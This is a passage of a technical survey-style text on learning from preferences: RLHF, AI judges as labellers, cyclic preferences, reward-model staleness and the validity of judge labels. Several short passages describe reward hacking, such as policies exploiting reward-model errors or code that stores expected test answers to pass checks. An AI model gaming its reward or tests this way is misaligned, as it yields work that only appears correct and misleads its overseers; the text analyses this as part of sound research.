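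RLHF could hardly work by black-box search. The bound of $\sqrt{d/T}$ is small only when the number of rankings, $T$, is much larger than the number of parameters, $d$. Ouyang and colleagues' smallest model had 1.3 billion parameters, and their contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. Training succeeded because the developers knew how the policy's probabilities depended on its parameters and could calculate gradients directly. Only the human judgement was hidden, and they replaced it with a reward model they could compute.

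Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, object that ZO-RankSGD needs an oracle that ranks whole policies by their average performance without error. A labeller sees one response from each policy, and the better policy may happen to have produced the worse response. The labeller may also make a mistake.

Zhang and Ying therefore designed a method for this noisier situation. It changes the policy's parameters slightly, generates responses from the old and new versions, and asks $M$ people which response in each pair they prefer. It uses the share who prefer the new version's response to estimate how much better that version is, then combines the estimates from many such changes to choose a direction for updating the parameters. The method provably converges, but its error bound includes a term that grows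 with $d^2$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{M}$. With a billion parameters, reducing that term to about 1 would take around $10^{36}$ answers per pair, ignoring constants. The result proves that a search without a reward model is possible in principle, but the method is far from practical for training a large model with human labellers.

Whether a stable $f$ exists depends on human preferences. Zhang and Ying describe the usual justification for assuming that it does, the random utility model, which dates from the 1920s. In this model, each option has one utility that everyone shares and another that differs from person to person, and everyone picks the option with the higher total. If the individual part follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. On this account, the shared part is the human objective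 and disagreement is noise around it.

But the comparisons look the same if the disagreement is real. Suppose two people slightly prefer a short answer, and a third cannot use it without the details it leaves out. The labels show only a two-to-one majority. Liu, Shi and Sun ask what the target should then be: the average utility, the utility of some subgroup, a separate utility for each person, or an aggregate that protects against bad outcomes. The labels don't determine the target, so a developer who pools them has already chosen one.

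### When a group's preferences fit no single score

In some cases no shared objective of the usual kind can exist. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, construct an example with three people and three responses. With invented names, it looks like this:

| Person | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | C | A | B |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Chen | A | B | C |

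Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Ana and Chen prefer A to B, Ben and Chen prefer B to C, and Ana and Ben prefer C to A, each a two-thirds majority. No set of rewards can represent this kind of cycle.

A reward model trained on these people's labels will still produce scores. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores give each response the correct average win rate against the responses in the training data. When the Bradley-Terry model does not hold, the scores therefore depend on which responses the data contains.

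If A, B and C appear equally often, each wins half of its comparisons and all three get the same reward. If the reference policy instead produces B half the time and A and C a quarter of the time each, A gets the highest reward, because most people prefer it to B, the response it is most often compared with. The fitted model then predicts that 58 percent of people prefer A to C, although two thirds of them prefer C to A. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the final policy would produce A 71 percent of the time and C 2 percent. If C had been the most common response, B would have received the highest reward. People's preferences are the same in every case, so the winner depends on how often each response is sampled and not on some hidden standard of theirs.

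It is hard to know how often cyclic preferences matter in practice. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological studies of inconsistent choices going back to 1954. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained two models on the same human comparisons. One model scored each response separately, and the other read both responses together. The model that read both together predicted preferences better. Cycles could explain that result, but a simpler possible explanation is that comparing two texts is easier when both are in view.

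Zhang and colleagues respond to the problem by dropping the hidden reward. They assume only a general preference oracle: for any prompt $x$ and any two responses, there is some probability $\mathbb{P}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ that the first wins, and each query returns one random answer with that probability. Nothing forces the probabilities for different pairs to fit together. Training then becomes a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the response that wins:

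$$J(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim \pi_1,\, y_2 \sim \pi_2}\big[\mathbb{P}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

The goal is a Nash policy, which wins at least half the time against every other policy. In the example above, a policy that always gives A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always gives C. The Nash policy gives each response a third of the time. The Nash policy also changes gradually as the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe a similar group in which a tiny change in the mix of people makes a reward-maximising policy switch entirely from one response to another, while the Nash policy barely changes.

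*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the winning policy is also called the von Neumann winner, and traces several versions of the approach. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the approach to image generators, with a KL penalty that keeps both players close to the reference policy.

With a general preference oracle, the black-box description is still partly right, because there is an unobserved human quantity to learn about, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another. But this quantity is no longer a hidden measure of quality, because how well a policy does depends on the policy it is compared with.

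The choice between the two goals can matter even when people's preferences fit a single score exactly. In another of Munos and colleagues' examples, the goals favour different policies because the set of available policies is restricted, a restriction that a strong KL penalty could approximate. The policy with the highest average reward wins only 49 in 99 comparisons against another permitted policy. Developers could not determine which of these policies they ought to want by collecting more comparisons.

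### When the oracle is a judge

Liu, Shi and Sun describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers a response with the probability that a model does. In some respects, RLAIF is closer to the mathematical problem than RLHF is.

A judge is cheap enough to query throughout training, so it can evaluate the policy's latest responses as the policy changes. Lee and colleagues, for example, had the judge score every new response. If the judge's weights and prompt are fixed, its standards also do not change through fatigue or drift from one week to the next.

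The judge's choices may still not fit a single score. They can even break the one rule that Munos and colleagues impose on a preference model, that the probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A add up to one. For example, a judge that favours whichever answer comes first breaks this rule. Averaging over the two orders restores it, but the judge may still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Having the judge rate each response separately rules out such cycles, but only because ratings can always be put in order.

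The judge is also much less of a black box. ZO-RankSGD learns only from rankings, but developers can often read the judge's probability for each response. They can also rewrite its instructions and rerun the same comparison. If they have the judge's weights, they can calculate how its verdict depends on each word. But they cannot observe the human preference that the verdict is supposed to represent.

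Human preferences reach the labels through the judge's training, which often includes human preference labels, and through its written instructions. Developers may also compare some of the judge's labels with human ones and change the prompt or the judge when the two disagree. Only this check involves people looking at the kind of response being labelled. If the developers check summaries and then use the judge for medical advice, the labels for medical advice depend entirely on the training and the instructions. Munos and colleagues suggest a stronger version of the check, which starts with a prompted language model and then trains it on human labels to produce a preference model.

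Tang and colleagues tested a different oracle by keeping ZO-RankSGD the same and replacing their own rankings of images with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. Some of the resulting images were worse than the ones the process had started from. The same optimiser had improved images under human rankings, so the difference came from the oracle. However, the experiment covered only a handful of images, and the people who judged the results had also supplied the human rankings. CLIP also dates from 2021 and learned from noisy web data, so a recent judge might do much better.

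### Three readings of the judge's labels

There are at least three ways to understand what a policy learns from a judge. They all involve the same calculations but differ in what counts as a wrong label.

On the most favourable interpretation, the judge is a noisy measure of the human objective, much like one more labeller. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence for this. It measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about which of two responses was better. GPT-4 agreed 65 percent of the time, about as often as another crowdworker from the same pool (66 percent).

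If the judge's remaining errors were random, they would do limited harm. Flipping a quarter of all labels at random reduces a 73 percent preference to about 62 percent. Random flips at that rate cannot turn a majority into a minority, so the correct order can still be recovered with enough labels.

But GPT-4's errors were not very random. Dubois and colleagues compared single labels with the majority of three others from the same source, and the disagreement rate was 0.35 for crowdworkers and 0.1 for GPT-4. GPT-4 was very consistent but still disagreed with people a third of the time, so it must often have disagreed in the same way. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in a majority of only three people, but random error by GPT-4 can explain little of it. The position and length biases described earlier also suggest that its errors were systematic.

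The judge may have a different objective that resembles the human one. Dubois and colleagues' training results fit this description. They started with a version of LLaMA 7B, a small open model, and people preferred its responses to those of OpenAI's Davinci003 in 44 percent of comparisons. Training it with PPO on GPT-4's labels raised the figure to 50 percent, and training it on human labels raised it to 55 percent. Training on GPT-4's labels therefore produced about half the improvement that training on human labels did. The margins are small, and such figures have a standard error of nearly two points. The same pool of crowdworkers also supplied both the human training labels and the final verdicts, which probably helped the model trained on human labels.

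A judge model's objective can differ from the human one without being worse. If the judge finds an error in a proof, it will disagree with labellers who missed the error, but they would probably accept the correction. On this reading, the labels' validity depends on how far the two objectives agree on the responses that the trained policy ends up giving. Those responses may be unlike the ones on which anyone has compared the objectives.

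The remaining possibility is that the objective is the text of the instructions. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues wrote down principles and asked the judge to apply them, rather than to predict what a crowdworker would choose. On this view, a label is wrong when it misapplies the principle, even if most labellers would agree with it. A written objective is attractive because people can read it, argue about it and change it, which nobody can do with the preferences of 40 contractors. The case for it is strongest when the text is specific. If a physician writes that an answer about chest pain must advise emergency care, the physician has already made the important decision, and the judge only has to check for that advice.

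Most instructions are vaguer than that. An instruction to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly" person would say leaves the judge to decide nearly everything. Even with physicians' rubrics, the three judges in Ye, Yue and colleagues' experiment gave the same model's answers very different scores. Bai and colleagues also rewrote their principles when their model became too harsh for their liking, so a human preference that appeared nowhere in the instructions determined what the instructions should be.

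The imagined judge from the background section had learned only from text written before 2018, so it preferred the answer naming Jacob Zuma. It would make the same mistake every time, so the mistake isn't noise. The judge misapplied its instructions if they asked for the more accurate answer, but if they asked only for the more concise one, its label was correct and the instructions were at fault.

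The safest reading is that the training fits an objective different from the human one, because the loss pulls the policy towards the judge's probabilities wherever they come from. Developers who want to claim more need evidence from their own judge and prompts. They could show that the judge's disagreements with people are unrelated to any feature of the responses, or that the judge applies the developers' principles as intended. A smooth training run does not establish either.

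### Models that play the human in experiments

Researchers also use language models to simulate human labellers when they want to find out which training algorithm learns best from human preferences. Paying people to label data for every experiment would be slow and expensive. The aim is to find an algorithm that developers can later use with human labels, and nobody has to deploy the policy trained in the simulation.

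Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm for this. They first used GPT-4 with a single prompt, but its labels were too consistent to resemble those of a human crowd. They replaced it with 13 simulated labellers, made from several models and prompts, and flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

They then ran the whole process twice, once with simulated labels and evaluation and once with people in both roles. The two rankings of methods were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.94 without several existing models that they had evaluated but not trained.

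The added noise was essential. When people supplied the labels, the policies improved for a while and then got worse as they learned to exploit errors in the reward model. The noisy simulation reproduced this decline. With labels from GPT-4 alone, there was no decline, so a researcher would have concluded that one can optimise for much longer than is safe. These labels also made picking the best of 1,024 responses look much better than PPO, although PPO did better with human labels.

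The more realistic simulator produced worse labels for training. People preferred the policy trained on them to Davinci003 43 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent before that training and 50 percent for the policy trained on labels from GPT-4 alone. An experiment needs labels with the same faults as human ones, but those faults make the labels worse for training a policy.

Dubois and colleagues acknowledge limits to their validation. The instructions were simple and involved no follow-up questions, every policy they trained started from the same small model, and the human results came from 13 crowdworkers who tended to favour longer answers. The simulator also got one comparison badly wrong. It gave ChatGPT a win rate of 61 percent and the best PPO policy 47 percent, but people gave ChatGPT 53 percent and the PPO policy 55 percent.

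Other researchers use simulated labellers to study which comparisons to ask for. They treat fine-tuning as a contextual dueling bandit, where a learner receives a prompt, chooses two responses, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best policy with few comparisons. Liu and colleagues use several reward models trained on the same labels. Their method picks one response that a randomly chosen reward model rates highly, then pairs it with the response for which the models disagree most about which of the two would win. On a summarising task, it needed between a fifth and a half as many comparisons as a method that chose responses at random.

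In most of these experiments, an existing reward model stood in for the human labeller and always gave the same answer to the same question. Liu and colleagues then replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, whose answers varied more. Their own method still did best, but a rival method that had looked strong learned quickly at first, then fell behind both ordinary training and another rival that had looked weak. Conclusions about algorithms can therefore depend on which model simulates the human, and an experiment with only one simulated labeller would not reveal this.

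*Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that also selects the prompts, choosing those where its estimate of the best response's quality is most uncertain. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels and GPT-4o judged the trained policies. The method generally beat random selection, although Mehta and colleagues describe the results as somewhat noisy.

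A study like this treats the judge as right by definition, as Christiano and colleagues' experiments did with the program that looked up the true reward. The results can show that one algorithm learns GPT-4o-mini's preferences with fewer questions than another, but not that anyone else shares those preferences. The reduction in questions also may not carry over to human labellers, who contradict themselves and one another more often, so the algorithm may learn less from a single well-chosen question.

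## How this training differs from classical reinforcement learning

Preference fine-tuning uses algorithms from reinforcement learning but applies them to an unusual problem. CartPole, a common textbook exercise, is a more typical one. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged upright on top of it, and the policy has to keep the pole from falling. At each step the policy receives the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. It then pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force, and the laws of motion determine the next values. In the version Lambert describes, every step earns 1 point while the pole stays within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The attempt ends when either passes its limit.

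In classical reinforcement learning, the goal is to collect as many points as possible, usually with a discount that makes later points count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a point 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of a point now.

### CartPole and a chatbot side by side

The table below follows Lambert's comparison of standard reinforcement learning with RLHF.

| Feature | CartPole | Fine-tuning a chatbot on preferences |
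|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | A fixed rule in the simulator | A reward model trained on preference labels |
| State transitions | Each push changes the next state | None: the next prompt comes from a dataset |
| Action | One push, left or right | A whole response |
| When reward arrives | After every step | Once, for the finished response |
| Horizon | Many steps | Usually one |
| Starting policy | Random | A pretrained language model |
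| KL penalty | None | Keeps the policy near the reference policy |

Several of these differences come from the lack of state transitions. In CartPole, a bad push at step 20 may not bring the pole down until step 60, and the algorithm has to work out which push caused the fall. In chatbot training, the answer to one prompt has no effect on the next prompt. Researchers call a problem with only one decision a bandit, after the slot machine. A bandit has no later rewards to discount, so developers set the discount factor to 1.

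The starting policy matters more for language models because they have many more possible actions. CartPole has two, so a policy that starts with random pushes soon finds useful actions. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of LLaMA, whose vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows around $10^{450}$ different responses of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. A random policy would never find a good response, so training has to start from a model that already writes well.

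This also helps explain the KL penalty. Training can damage the many abilities a pretrained model already has, and the reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on. Neither problem arises in CartPole, where the policy starts out random and the simulator's rule gives the intended number of points in every state the policy could reach.

### One action or hundreds

A response can also be treated as a sequence of actions rather than a single one, since a language model produces text one token at a time. The state is then the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text. A response of 300 tokens becomes an episode of 300 steps, which is more like an episode of CartPole.

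The standard pipeline treats a response partly as a sequence of actions and partly as a single action. PPO works token by token and applies the KL penalty at every token, but the reward model is trained to score complete responses, so PPO receives its score only at the last token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) calls this "an interesting contradiction". It shows that DPO, which was originally derived by treating the response as a single action, also has a consistent token-level interpretation.

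Their argument uses the value of a state, $V(s)$, which is the total future reward that the best policy can expect from that point, after allowing for the KL penalty. If token $a$ takes the text from state $s$ to state $s'$, the best policy satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

The left-hand side is DPO's implicit reward for a single token. The right-hand side is the token's own reward plus the amount by which the token raised the value of the partial response.

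In the South African president example, if the Ramaphosa answer has a reward of 1, the other answer has a reward of 0, $\beta$ is 0.5, and the reference policy gives the Ramaphosa answer 40 percent of the time, the starting state has a value of 0.63. If the rest of the answer is certain after "Cyril", that token raises the value to 1, so its implicit reward is 0.37 and the tokens after it have an implicit reward of 0. "Jacob" lowers the value to 0, so its implicit reward is −0.63. The implicit rewards of "Cyril" and "Jacob" differ by 1, as do the rewards for the whole answers.

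In this example, the credit goes to the token that decided the answer. A preference label does not identify that token. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a preference depends only on the sum of the token rewards in each response, so a single label fits equally well whether the fault lies in the first sentence or the last. The trained model can learn how to divide the credit only from patterns across many pairs. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues report that DPO does this to some extent.

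Scores for individual tokens or sentences would make training faster, but Chaudhari and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to give feedback on unfinished sentences. Such feedback would also often be hard to interpret. For example, if the question is who is president of South Africa, an answer that begins "Jacob Zuma" might go on to say that he left office in 2018 and that Cyril Ramaphosa succeeded him. Labellers therefore judge complete responses, and the reward model learns to do the same. A language model judge could score fragments cheaply, but its scores would be just as ambiguous. Lee and colleagues leave open how to use a judge's feedback to assign credit to smaller parts of a response.

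### A reward that defines the task and a label that is evidence

The source of the reward is the most important row in the table for validity. In CartPole, points define success, so a policy that earns 500 points is better than one that earns 200, and no later evidence could show that ranking to be wrong.

A designer can still choose a bad reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes programs that exploited flaws in a simulator, collected points for intermediate steps without ever reaching the goal, or left a game early to avoid losing points. In each case the software calculated the reward correctly, but the rule didn't match what the designer wanted, so the remedy was to write a different rule.

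With preference labels, no rule exists to begin with. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the environment in RLHF as "partly social", because the reward comes from human judgement or from a model's estimate of it. Chaudhari and colleagues set out what this means mathematically. They write the human objective as $R^*$ and call it the oracular reward. A reward model with parameters $\phi$ is a hypothesis about $R^*$, and the feedback $D$ is the evidence:

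$$\Pr(\phi \mid D) \propto \Pr(D \mid R_\phi)\,\Pr(\phi)$$

The first factor on the right is the chance of seeing these labels if the hypothesis were true. The second is how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand.

Suppose a developer starts out thinking it equally likely that 73 percent or 27 percent of people prefer the Ramaphosa answer, and considers no other possibilities. If 7 people out of 10 choose that answer, the odds become about 53 to 1 in favour of 73 percent. The other 3 labels do not change what the population prefers, and some of them may be slips that people would correct if asked. A slip is a false label, whereas a point awarded under CartPole's rule cannot be false in this way because the rule defines what earns a point.

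Preference labels also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and responses. Even if every label were correct, Chaudhari and colleagues note, many different reward functions would fit the labelled responses perfectly and score the rest differently. Almost all of these functions are wrong somewhere outside the labelled data. CartPole doesn't have this problem, because its simulator can apply the reward rule to any state.

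This affects how developers find out whether training has worked. In CartPole they can count the points, but in preference training they can't measure the average of $R^*$, only the average of the reward model's estimate of it. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that a rise in the estimate may be uninformative if the reward model is inaccurate on the responses being scored. Developers can ask people to compare the old and new policies, but this produces more labels, not a direct measurement of $R^*$. The people who evaluate the policy may also want different things from those who labelled the training data.

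One could reasonably object that this distinction is too sharp. The same survey that lists the failures of designed rewards also describes RLHF as letting people define the objective and refine it during training, which would mean that a labeller partly sets the standard as well as reporting on it. This fits someone who is training a personal assistant, because their considered choices settle what the standard is. It fits a hired contractor less well, because the contractor has to guess what an absent user would want and can guess wrongly.

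### When a judge supplies the evidence

The calculation above assumed that each label is one person's choice. To infer human preferences from a judge's labels, the developer also needs to know how likely the judge is to choose each answer when people prefer one or the other.

The imagined judge from the background section, trained only on text from before 2018, shows what happens if the developer leaves this out. It favours the Ramaphosa answer 27 percent of the time. If 27 of its 100 labels go to that answer and the developer treats them as human choices, the developer will calculate odds of about $10^{20}$ to 1 in favour of the wrong hypothesis. The arithmetic is correct, but more labels of this kind would only make the developer more confident in the error.

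Chaudhari and colleagues intend their analysis to cover RLAIF as well, by assuming that some procedure converts the feedback on labelled responses into their true oracular rewards. For human labels, this is an assumption about how people make choices, which psychologists and statisticians have studied for about a century. If a language model judge writes the labels, the assumption is instead about one model with one prompt, and developers can test it only by comparing the judge's choices with people's.

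### Stale reward models and direct scoring

Unlike CartPole's rule, reward models also go out of date. In the usual setup, the reward model learns from responses from the initial policy. As training changes the policy, its responses resemble those examples less, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model "stale".

A chatbot might start out writing three-sentence answers and learn, over thousands of updates, to write long ones with headings and bullet points. If the labelled pairs contained hardly any headings, the reward model's scores for answers with headings are unreliable. Labelling new pairs and retraining the reward model would help, but both take time.

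Lee and colleagues' alternative, direct-RLAIF, does without the reward model. The judge instead rates every new response from 1 to 10 during training, as described earlier. If $P(i \mid y, x)$ is the probability it gives to rating $i$, with the ten probabilities rescaled to add up to one, the score is

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y, x)$$

The developers then rescale this to between −1 and 1.

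Suppose the judge gives one summary a 10 percent chance of a 6, 30 percent of a 7, 50 percent of an 8 and 10 percent of a 9. The mean rating is 7.6, which becomes a reward of 0.47 if the rescaling is linear. Another summary gets 10 percent for a 7, 60 percent for an 8 and 30 percent for a 9, so its mean is 8.2 and its reward is 0.60. The most likely rating is 8 for both, so using only that rating would give them the same reward.

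The reward can no longer go stale, because the judge was never trained on the early policy's responses. In Lee and colleagues' test on summaries, people preferred the resulting policy 60 percent of the time over one trained with a reward model that had learned from the labels of a same-size judge. The researchers suggest that the improvement came from avoiding both staleness and the loss from distilling the judge into a reward model, but they did not separate the two effects.

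Direct scoring requires running the judge on every response throughout training. To save computing power, Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge in these experiments, although its preference labels had matched people's choices least often. Developers can more easily use a large judge when it only has to label a dataset once. They may therefore have to choose between a better judge whose labels train a reward model that becomes outdated as the policy changes, and a weaker judge that scores every response directly.

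Direct-RLAIF looks much more like CartPole. A fixed judge with a fixed prompt can be applied to any response, just as the simulator's rule can be applied to any state. If the developers define the task as getting high ratings from this judge, no rating can be false. But most people want good summaries rather than high ratings for their own sake, so validity depends on whether this judge and prompt were the right choice of reward. The designer of a classical reward faces the same question.

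A designer can work out what CartPole's reward rule will encourage, because the rule fits in one sentence. It is harder to predict what a language model judge will encourage. Nobody can tell from the judge's weights which odd responses it will rate highly, and reinforcement learning is good at finding those responses. A judge that overrates headings will keep overrating them, even when the responses come from the latest version of the model being trained.

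The choice of reward scale is also part of the task, because it changes the trained policy even when the ranking of responses stays the same. When a reward model fits preference labels, a difference of 1 between two responses means that about 73 percent of labellers would choose the higher-scoring one. A difference of 1 between ratings has no such fixed meaning. With rewards from −1 to 1 and $\beta$ at 0.5, the KL-regularised objective can multiply the odds between two responses by at most 55. If the developers had rescaled the same ratings to run from 0 to 1, the limit would be about 7.

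### Are preferences harder to learn from?

A comparison contains less information than a reward, because it shows which of two rewards is larger but not what either one is. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, found that under certain assumptions this makes learning only slightly harder.

They prove it by placing an interface between an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, which needs numerical rewards, and a preference oracle, which only compares whole episodes. For a chatbot, an episode is a response.

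1. It begins with a set of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, and it records one episode from a random policy to use as a benchmark.
2. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new episode, the interface checks how far the remaining candidates disagree about it, relative to the benchmark. If they nearly agree, it returns their answer without consulting the oracle.
3. Otherwise it asks the oracle to compare the new episode with the benchmark many times and converts the share of wins into a difference in reward.
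4. It discards the candidates that fit the answers badly.

If the algorithm can tolerate small errors in its rewards, it finds a nearly optimal policy in as many episodes as it would need with true rewards. The number of questions to the oracle depends on how complicated the set of candidate rewards is and how accurate the rewards must be, and does not grow with the number of episodes. Asking for labels only when the existing ones leave the reward uncertain could also, in principle, remedy staleness, because unfamiliar responses would prompt new questions.

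The proof makes strong assumptions. The true reward must exist and belong to a known set of candidates, and the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities must be known in advance and never become too flat. The logistic function flattens at the extremes, so if one response wins 99.995 percent of the time, it is hard to tell from comparisons whether its reward is higher by 10 or by 12. The bound on the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the function's smallest slope, so allowing reward differences of up to 10 instead of 1 makes the bound nearly 20 million times larger, all else being equal. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis would reduce this.

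They also show that these assumptions are needed. Suppose people always prefer outcome A to B and B to C, and a policy must choose between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C. If the rewards for A, B and C are 1, 0 and −0.5, the gamble is better, but if they are 0.5, 0 and −1, it is worse. Both sets of rewards fit the comparisons perfectly, so no number of labels can determine which option is better.

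A similar problem arises with noisy choices if nobody knows the function that links rewards to choices. Suppose A beats B 70 percent of the time, B beats C 80 percent of the time and A beats C about 90 percent of the time. The logistic function fits these figures with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39, while another function that Wang and colleagues construct fits them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61 percent chance of A and a 39 percent chance of C is then slightly worse than B under the logistic rewards and slightly better under the others. (The paper prints the two chances the other way round, which would make B better in both cases.)

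How consistently people choose one response over another shows how much better it is. A judge that gives the same hard label every time shows only which response is better. That order is enough to identify the best response to a single prompt, but the KL-regularised objective also depends on the size of the difference. A soft label appears to supply that size, but it comes from the judge's token probabilities, which need not match the share of people who would prefer that response.

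Wang and colleagues also treat preferences that no single score can represent. The goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. If the preference depends only on the final state, as when people judge a cleaning robot by the state of the kitchen, two copies of a standard algorithm can learn by playing against each other. After each round the oracle compares the two final states, and the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser 0. The algorithm must be designed for rewards that change from round to round, because each copy's opponent keeps improving. Chatbot responses meet the final-state condition, since the final state contains the whole text.

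They conclude that learning from an oracle's answers, as RLHF does, may be no harder than standard reinforcement learning. If the oracle is a judge whose choices meet the assumptions, the theorem guarantees a policy that is nearly optimal by the standard of the judge's reward, whether or not any person shares that standard.

### Agents and checkable rewards

Much current training no longer fits the chatbot column of the table, because developers also train language models as agents that use tools and act over many steps. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agent training with preference training in much the same terms as Lambert uses for classical reinforcement learning. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug reads files, edits them and runs the program. Each action changes what it sees next, it never sees everything at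 once, and a careless early edit can cause a failure twenty steps later. The reward may come partly from progress along the way or, as in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), only at the end for completing the task.

Whether training involves state transitions and a long horizon depends on the task, and a task can have both even when a judge supplies the reward. If an agent spends an hour researching a report and a judge then scores the result, the episode resembles CartPole in both respects, but the score is open to the same doubts as a judge's score for a single chatbot response.

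When a program can check an answer, the reward can come from that check instead of a judgment of quality. Lambert contrasts a request to explain opportunity cost, where someone has to judge clarity and completeness, with a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. For the sum, a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. For code, the program runs tests, which might check that a Fibonacci function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

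Most such training uses no reward model. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the KL penalty, partly because the rewards in this training are harder to exploit and partly to let the policy explore further during long runs. Whether developers use the penalty therefore depends on how much they trust the reward, as well as how much they want to preserve what the model can already do.

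An output can pass a check and still not be what the developers want. A function that stores the three expected answers would pass the Fibonacci tests and fail on any other input. Passing the tests earns the reward, but it is only evidence that the code is correct. Unlike with a judge, a developer can read the tests, see what they leave out and add more.

Developers often use both sources of reward to train the same model. According to Lambert, the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. A policy trained this way can improve at mathematics through rewards that anyone can verify, while its tone, tact and choice of what to include still depend on preference labels.

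## What would make a model's preference label valid

A preference label can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure, while reliability is how consistently it gives the same answer. Developers can check reliability by running a judge again. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that modern measurement theory treats validity as a property of how people interpret a score, not of the instrument. For example, a thermometer reading of 38 degrees is a good measure of body temperature but a poor measure of how ill someone is.

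### Three possible targets

Developers might want any of three things from a label:

- a prediction of which response a particular person would choose
- a prediction of how a population's choices would divide
- a record of which response better meets a written standard

Suppose someone with chest pain asks whether to wait until morning. Response A is warm and detailed and suggests rest, while response B tells the person in two lines to call an ambulance. Seventy percent of people prefer A, Maria prefers B, and the developers' written standard requires answers to such questions to advise emergency care. A hard label for B predicts Maria's choice and applies the standard correctly, but it does not match the majority's preference. A soft label of 70 percent for A describes the population exactly but favours the response that breaks the standard.

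In 2025, OpenAI asked people to rank four responses to each prompt by their own preference, and had a reasoning model rank the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. According to a summary on the website LLMBase, the two rankings had roughly 80 percent agreement. Where they differ, the model may have applied the Spec correctly but failed to predict the person's preference.

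Language models are not yet good at predicting a particular person's preferences. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who could choose either response or neither. They then showed a model up to eight of one person's earlier judgements and asked it to predict that person's choices on new pairs. In the set-up they recommend, the model was also given the person's spoken explanations. It was right 58 percent of the time on harmlessness and 56 percent on helpfulness, compared with 48 and 50 percent for the same model without examples.

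On average across the set-ups, though, the personalised judges did not significantly beat a rule that always predicts a person's most common answer. The judges were older models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, so we don't know how predictable people's answers were.

### What an agreement rate measures

The usual test of a judge is how often its labels match human ones. The test is easy to run because many datasets already contain human labels and developers need only the judge's verdicts. It also identifies bad judges, since one that matches human labels no more often than chance is useless for predicting them, but high agreement is harder to interpret.

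If 80 percent of people prefer the same answer in every pair, two people chosen at random agree $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68$ percent of the time, either by both siding with the majority or by both siding with the minority. A judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person 80 percent of the time, so it scores higher than human agreement on this test even though its labels leave out the 20 percent who disagree. A judge that picked the majority's answer at random 80 percent of the time would reproduce the population's split exactly but score only 68 percent.

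The result holds for other numbers too. If a share $p$ of people hold the majority view, a judge that always picks the majority's answer exceeds human agreement by $(2p-1)(1-p)$, which is positive whenever $p$ is between one half and one. We should therefore expect any such judge to score "better than human agreement."

The overall agreement rate also doesn't show whose preferences the judge misses. Suppose the judge always picks the majority's choice, and a fifth of people disagree with the majority on each pair. If a different fifth disagrees each time, the judge matches each person about 80 percent of the time. If the same people always disagree, perhaps because they want short answers, the judge never matches them and always matches everyone else. The overall rate is 80 percent in both cases. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators departed from the majority label on 20 percent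 of harmlessness items and 23 percent of helpfulness items, and a judge that always predicted the majority would get all those judgements wrong.

None of this matters if the developers only want the majority's answer. If they want the labels to represent the population, they need soft labels and a score that rewards reporting the correct share, such as squared error. In the example, a judge that reports 100 percent for the majority's answer has an average squared error of 0.20, and a judge that reports 80 percent has 0.16. Norman and colleagues left such scores out of their study because they lacked token probabilities.

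### Chance, ties and surface features

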